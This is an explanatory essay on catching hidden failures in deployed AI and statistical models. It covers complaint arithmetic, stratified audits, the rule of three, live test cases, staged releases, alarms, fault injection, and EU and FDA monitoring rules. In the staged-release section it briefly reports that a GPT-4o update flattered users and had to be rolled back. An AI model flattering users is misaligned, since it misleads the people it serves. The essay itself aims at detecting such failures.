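By the time a company meets to decide on a release, its metrics usually have agreed thresholds and somebody responsible for them, while a tester's remark that the new version seems slightly off has neither. The people at the meeting would also face definite consequences from a delay, whereas the harm from a bad release is uncertain and falls mostly on others.

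Boisjoly, one of the engineers who opposed Challenger's launch, said that cold weather moved the joint "away from goodness", but could not say by how much. NASA's engineering culture called for numerical arguments, and Vaughan argues that Thiokol's engineers shared that standard and knew their case fell short of it. They also felt that night that they had to prove the launch was unsafe, when normally they had to show that it was safe.

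A complaint can justify a delay even when it is probably mistaken. Suppose 5% of releases have a serious fault, and testers express unease about 60% of the faulty ones and 15% of the sound ones. After such a complaint, the chance of a fault is

(0.05 × 0.60) / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.15) = 17%

The release is still probably fine. But if a faulty release would be more than about six times as bad as a delay, and the delay would reveal the fault, waiting is better.

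Passing tests are strong evidence against a fault only if the tests could have detected it. Suppose 95% of sound releases pass all the tests, and so do 90% of releases with a particular kind of fault, because none of the tests measures it. If the chance of that fault was 17.4% before testing, a pass lowers it only to 16.6%. Organisations can easily treat passing results as evidence against a complaint about something the tests don't measure. OpenAI seems to have done this before it released the GPT-4o update.

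### In defence of the numbers

A company that delayed a release whenever somebody was uneasy would release very little, and most complaints reflect normal variation. If a service receives an average of 100 complaints a day, independently of one another, it will receive 120 or more on about ten days a year by chance alone. Real complaints vary even more, because people copy one another on social media. Anthropic's engineers therefore reasonably, but wrongly, treated the first reports about Claude in August 2025 as noise.

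People who complain are also not typical of everyone a model affects. One NIST participant expected that most users would ignore a pop-up survey, or that only unhappy ones would answer it. A company that responds to the customers who complain most may neglect those who don't know they received a wrong answer. A count based on a random sample includes these people too, which is one of the best reasons to rely on numbers.

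Better numbers would have helped the engineers in the Challenger case. Their charts concentrated on flights with damaged rings, and among those flights damage did not seem to depend much on temperature. A relationship appears when the undamaged flights are added. In the 23 earlier flights with usable records, all four launches below 65°F had damage in the boosters' main joints, compared with three of the 19 warmer ones. If damage had nothing to do with temperature, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage is 0.4%. That figure somewhat overstates the case, because the 65°F cut-off was chosen after seeing the results. Boisjoly and three co-authors also argued in 2002 that the engineers did not have the temperatures needed to make such a chart that night.

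Hindsight makes it hard to learn from disasters. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that knowing how an event turned out makes people think the outcome was more predictable. Investigators also start from an accident and search backwards for warnings, and in a large organisation they will nearly always find some. To judge how informative a warning was, they also need to know how often similar warnings were not followed by an accident.

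The Baker Panel's review provides a rough comparison because it covered all five of BP's US refineries, not just the one that had exploded. It found toleration of serious deviations from safe practice at every one, according to Convenience Store News' *Panel Finds Dangerous Conditions at BP's U.S. Refineries*. Predicting an explosion like Texas City's at each refinery on that basis would have been wrong for four of the five, at least by the time of the review. Demanding repairs at all five would still have been right, since an overdue equipment test should be done whether or not an explosion would have followed.

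## Measurements that expose hidden failures, and what they cost

An operator can also test a model on a schedule, without waiting for a sign of trouble. The most direct test is to have people decide some of the model's cases again. How much this reveals depends mostly on which cases they review.

### Audits by slice

Suppose the insurer's adjusters re-decide 300 claims a month, chosen at random from all 100,000. They would expect to find 30 errors if the model handled every policy equally well, and 31 or 32 given that it gets 60% of claims on the new policy wrong. Chance alone often moves the count by five in either direction, so the adjusters can't detect the failure from the audit total.

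If the adjusters instead pick 30 claims from the new policy alone, they will find about 18 errors where they expected three. If the true error rate were 10%, the chance of finding 18 or more would be less than one in ten billion. A sample of 30 gives only a rough estimate, since 18 errors are compatible with any rate from about 41% to 77%, but the appropriate response is the same across that range.

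Statisticians call this stratified sampling. If each review takes half an hour and an adjuster costs $60 an hour, the 30 reviews cost $900. The wrong refusals cost customers $1.2 million a month.

An insurer that can't afford extra reviews could spread its 300 evenly over ten slices. It would then have to weight each slice's accuracy by its share of claims to get the overall accuracy, and the result would be less precise. If one slice holds 70% of the claims but gets only 30 reviews, the margin of error on overall accuracy grows from about 3.4 points to about 7.6. Keeping the 300 random reviews and adding 30 on the new policy avoids this but costs 10% more.

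The adjusters should decide each claim before they see the model's answer, because people tend to agree with an answer they have already seen. Even then, an audit misses errors that the adjusters share with the model. Adjusters who haven't been trained on the new policy, for example, may also apply the old water damage exclusion.

Much more is known about the arithmetic of audits than about how well they work in practice. In their review of 136 sources, Naveed and colleagues cite an earlier review that found little evidence or practical guidance on monitoring AI performance in healthcare.

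### When an audit finds no errors

If the true error rate is p, the chance that n randomly chosen claims contain no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean audit:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3, so p ≈ 3/n

If n cases produce no failures, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Thirty claims without an error are therefore consistent with an error rate of up to 10%, and 300 with a rate of up to 1%. The space shuttle's 24 flights without a disaster before Challenger's last were consistent with a disaster rate of up to about 12%.

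The rule assumes that reviewers recognise every failure. If they catch only half, the limit doubles to 6/n. Small audits are good at finding a collapse in performance but poor at ruling out rare, serious errors. Showing that a dangerous error occurs in fewer than one case in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases without one. An operator may do better to stage the dangerous situation, for example by driving a robotaxi past a stopped school bus many times. These tests can show whether the car fails in that situation, but not how often the situation arises on the road.

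### Fixed test cases on the live system

A fixed test case is an input with a known right answer that the operator repeatedly sends through the live system, by the same route as a customer's request. People label it only once. A typical claims model always gives the same answer to the same input, so if even one of 100 stored claims gets a different decision from the day before, something in the system has changed.

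Language models are harder to test because their answers vary, and a test may not reach the faulty part of the system. If a fault affects a share q of requests, a tester needs to send about 3/q requests for a 95% chance of reaching it at least once, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. In August 2025, Anthropic misrouted 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, so about 375 test requests would have been enough. The share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service, where a tester would have needed about 1,700 requests. It stayed below 0.0004% on Google's, where a tester would have needed at least 750,000.

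A single test that reaches the faulty servers also proves little if their answers are only somewhat worse. Engineers can get better evidence by sending the same questions directly to each group of servers. If the wrong servers failed on 20% of short requests and the right ones on 10%, about 200 questions to each group would reveal the difference. Tests sent by the customers' route would have needed about 5,900 questions in each period, even at the fault's peak. Anthropic runs Claude on three families of chips and requires equivalent quality from all of them, so those are obvious groups to compare.

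After those bugs, Anthropic promised continuous live tests and developed evaluations that better distinguish working software from broken. When complaints about Claude Code came in 2026, Anthropic could immediately confirm that the API and the software that runs the models were unaffected. It doesn't credit the continuous tests for this, though such tests are good at ruling out part of a system.

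Fixed tests can't detect a change in the outside world. The stored claims won't cover the insurer's new policy until someone adds examples, and a change in the rules can make the stored answers wrong. But fixed tests can help explain audit results. If audit results get worse while fixed test results stay the same, the likely cause is a change in the claims or their correct answers rather than a software fault.

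### Staged release with a comparison group

In a staged release, a small share of users gets the new version while the rest keep the old one. If the operator assigns users at random and compares the two groups over the same period, a holiday or sales campaign affects both groups alike. Randomly withholding a sepsis model's alerts allows the same kind of comparison.

The smallest slice determines how long a stage has to last. If the insurer sends 5% of claims to a new version, it needs 18 days to collect 30 claims on the new policy. Collecting 30 from a slice that makes up 0.1% of claims would take six months.

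A quicker method is to run the new version silently alongside the old one on every claim and send adjusters only the claims on which they disagree. If the versions disagree on 2% of claims, the adjusters can sample only from those 2,000. This works for single decisions but much less well for a chatbot, because each reply affects what the user writes next. The method also misses any error that both versions make, such as refusing valid claims on the new policy.

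The public record of staged releases is mixed. Releasing to small groups first did not stop Anthropic's 2025 bugs, and OpenAI's trial users liked the flattering version of GPT-4o. After the problems in 2026, Anthropic promised gradual releases and "soak periods" for any change that might make Claude less capable. During a soak period, a change runs for a while before the company releases it more widely, so slow faults, such as the one in sessions left idle for an hour, have time to appear. Anthropic also said that more of its staff would use the exact public version of Claude Code, and that it would run a broad set of evaluations for every system prompt change. It has not published data on whether these measures work.

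### Handing unfamiliar cases to people

An operator can prevent some failures by setting an operating range, a written list of the conditions under which the model may decide alone. The system passes every other case to a person. The insurer could let the model decide only claims on policies that appeared in its training data. Adjusters would then handle all 1,000 monthly claims on the new policy, at a cost of $30,000. Their decisions would also give the insurer correct labels for training the next version.

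This works better here than abstaining when the model's confidence is low. Handing over the least confident 10% of all claims would cost $300,000 a month. If the model is as confident about claims on the new policy as about any others, abstaining would catch only about 10% of them and leave 540 of the 600 errors.

A declared range depends on the fields that define it, so it won't help if the system doesn't know which policy a claim falls under, or if a court ruling changes the right answer for claims under an old policy. Staff also need enough time to review the cases they receive. If the new policy grew to 10% of claims, reviewing them would take 5,000 hours a month, the work of about 30 full-time adjusters. Without those adjusters, the claims would pile up as Waymo's requests for help did during the San Francisco blackout. People also make mistakes, as when Waymo's remote assistant said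 that a school bus with active signals was not one.

### Complaints and overrides

Complaints become much more useful when an operator counts them by slice and divides each count by the number of decisions in that slice. Suppose customers on the insurer's older policies win appeals on 0.2% of claims. At that rate, the new policy would produce two successful appeals a month, but it produces 60.

The insurer could have noticed much earlier. When the new policy made up 0.1% of claims, the model made 60 errors a month on it, and about six of those customers would have won an appeal. At the normal rate, the expected number is 0.2. An alarm set at three successful appeals would have had a 94% chance of going off in any such month, with a false alarm about once in 70 years. But appeals take four months. Counting them when customers file is faster, but that count includes appeals without merit, so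 it needs its own baseline.

Recording the software version, platform and time with each complaint would make it easier to connect a rise in complaints to a particular change, which Anthropic struggled to do in 2025. In 2026, the company said it was able to find and fix the faults because users sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples.

Overrides, in which an employee rejects the model's decision, provide similar evidence sooner. But a low override rate can mean either that the model is right or that staff have stopped checking. Complaint counts also leave out the nine in ten customers in the example who accept a wrong refusal, so neither count can replace an audit.

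### An alarm with an owner and a decision

Suppose the insurer audits 30 claims from a slice each month and sets the alarm at eight errors. The table shows how often the alarm would go off.

| True error rate in the slice | Chance of an alarm in a month |
|---|---|
| 10% (normal) | 0.8% |
| 20% | 24% |
| 30% | 72% |
| 60% | Over 99.9% |

With ten such slices, the insurer should expect about one false alarm a year, rare enough for staff to take each one seriously. But the alarms are slow to detect moderate declines. If the error rate in a slice doubled to 20%, the alarm would take about four months on average to go off.

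Each alarm needs a named owner with the authority to act on it and a response decided in advance. For example, the rule might be that at eight errors the owner sends all claims on that policy to adjusters the same day. Otherwise, the people discussing the alarm will be those who have to explain the delay, and they may find reasons to wait. NASA did something similar when it repeatedly waived its own launch restriction.

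Handing the new policy's claims to adjusters for a week costs about $7,000, while a week of the failure costs customers about $280,000. If the adjusters would correct the errors, the handover is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real failure is above 2.5%. Rolling back to the previous version of the model would not help, because it was not trained on the new policy either. A rollback is the right decision when an update caused the fault, as with GPT-4o in April 2025.

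The owner needs to investigate a drift alarm before acting, because the right response depends on the cause. In an example from Leest and colleagues, a company should wait out a marketing campaign, retrain the model after a real change in customers' behaviour, and repair corrupted records. To tell these causes apart, the owner needs a record of campaigns and software changes as well as the drift chart. After an audit alarm, the owner can stop the model before looking for the cause, because people have already found wrong decisions.

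### Testing the alarm with known faults

An alarm may never have gone off because the system is healthy or because the alarm is broken. Engineers can use fault injection to find out which. They introduce a known fault, usually in a copy of the system so that customers aren't affected, and check whether the alarm goes off, the message reaches the owner, and the hand-over or rollback works.

To test for failures at the distribution boundary, the insurer could delete every burst-pipe claim from its training data, retrain the model and run this copy on last month's claims. Researchers similarly trained a weather model without strong cyclones. If the copy makes many more errors on burst pipes and no chart moves, the insurer has found a blind spot before a new policy exposes it. It could test D3M this way, or check whether its PSI chart moves when it simulates growth in the new policy. Retraining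 a small claims model is cheap, but a company that rents a large language model can't retrain it without selected data.

The insurer can also test its adjusters by planting claims with known answers among those they review. By the rule of three, adjusters who catch all 20 planted errors could still miss up to about 15% of similar errors.

In the closest example to fault injection in Anthropic's accounts, Anthropic reran its automated code reviewer on the change that had deleted Claude's reasoning. The newer model found the bug and the older one did not, but one known fault is far too few to estimate how many others either model would catch. Fault injection also covers only faults that somebody has imagined, and real faults may be subtler than planted ones.

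### What the law requires in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that score people's credit or screen job applicants, to monitor them after sale. Under Article 72, providers must collect and review data on how their systems perform in use, following a written plan. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents to national authorities within 15 days, within 10 days if someone has died, or within two days for widespread breaches of EU law or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. These limits run from when the provider or, in some cases, the company using the system becomes aware of the incident, so a failure that nobody has noticed triggers no report.

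Articles 72 and 73 have formally applied since August 2, 2026, but they cover only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk have been delayed. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed those rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A law firm's summary, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also says that the full high-risk regime no longer starts in August 2026. The classification rules now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Before those dates, Articles 72 and 73 probably can't be enforced against most providers.

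The new regulation also drops a plan for a compulsory monitoring template. The European Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2, 2027. Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules begin to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. The Commission's September 2025 notice on the *AI Act* offered draft guidance and a form for incident reports.

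The Act comes closest to requiring results by slice in its rules on technical documentation. According to the European Commission's *Annex 4* page, the documentation must include the system's overall expected accuracy and its accuracy for the specific groups of people on whom it is meant to be used. But the rule doesn't require anyone to measure each group's accuracy regularly after launch, and it covers groups of people, not types of insurance policy. The insurer's claims model would probably fall outside the high-risk rules anyway, because the only insurance uses on the Act's list are risk assessment and pricing for life and health cover.

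The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has mostly issued recommendations for AI in medical devices. HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices* quotes draft guidance under which manufacturers "should have a postmarket performance monitoring plan". In August 2025, the agency issued final guidance on predetermined change control plans, which let a manufacturer describe changes to its model in advance and then make them without a new application. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* notes that such a plan includes performance requirements for the changes, though the guidance is not binding. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) advises companies to match each planned change with testing and monitoring procedures.

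The FDA is still working out how to measure the performance of AI-enabled medical devices in use. Its request for practical methods closed on December 1, 2025, according to Yoo and Bailey's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*. RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices* reports that the agency acknowledged developers mostly test devices on past data or fixed benchmarks, which do not effectively predict performance in changing real-world conditions. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* lists forthcoming frameworks for real-world evaluation among the agency's priorities for 2026. IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft by an international group of regulators, treats monitoring and real-world evaluation as separate steps in a device's life.

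None of these documents creates a general, binding duty to report a device's live performance by slice. A hospital that wants such results usually has to measure them itself or ask for them in its contract.

### Labelling costs, privacy and slices nobody defined

The insurer can look for a collapse in accuracy without paying for many labels. It could start by labeling ten claims from a slice, for $300, and label more only if it finds problems. If the model is wrong on 60% of the slice, the chance of finding at least five errors in ten claims is 83%, compared with 0.2% if it is wrong on 10%.

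The objection is much stronger when only a specialist can judge a case. At $200 a review, 30 cases from each of 20 slices would cost a hospital $120,000 a month. Auditing each slice once a quarter would cut that to an average of $40,000 a month, but a failure could then go unnoticed for up to three months. If a small hospital can't afford even that, using the model for fewer kinds of patients may be better than using it unchecked.

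The insurer's adjusters already read claims, so privacy is less of a concern there than at a chatbot company such as Anthropic, which restricts its engineers' access to conversations. Fixed tests avoid this concern because they use no customer data. Feedback that users choose to submit is a reasonable supplement, but it isn't a random sample.

Measuring accuracy by ethnicity or disability requires sensitive data that many operators don't hold. In the European Union, providers of high-risk AI systems could already process such data to detect and correct bias. A 2026 regulation extends that permission to companies that use those systems, and to providers and users of other AI. The permission is still exceptional and applies only where the processing is strictly necessary.

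Failures are hardest to find in slices that nobody has defined, and these slices are the main reason to keep a random audit even though its total reveals so little. The 300 random claims include about three on the new policy each month, and the model gets about two of them wrong. If adjusters write down why each decision was wrong, they will have about 11 notes on the same water damage exclusion after six months, and someone may see the pattern. The insurer could find such failures sooner by keeping a list of everything that has changed since training, such as new policies, regions and repair firms, and auditing each item when it first appears.

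Even random audits can miss failures in very small slices. If a slice makes up 0.1% of claims, a year of audits would include only three or four cases from it. If the model got 60% of them wrong, the adjusters would see about two errors, probably months apart, among about 360 other errors.
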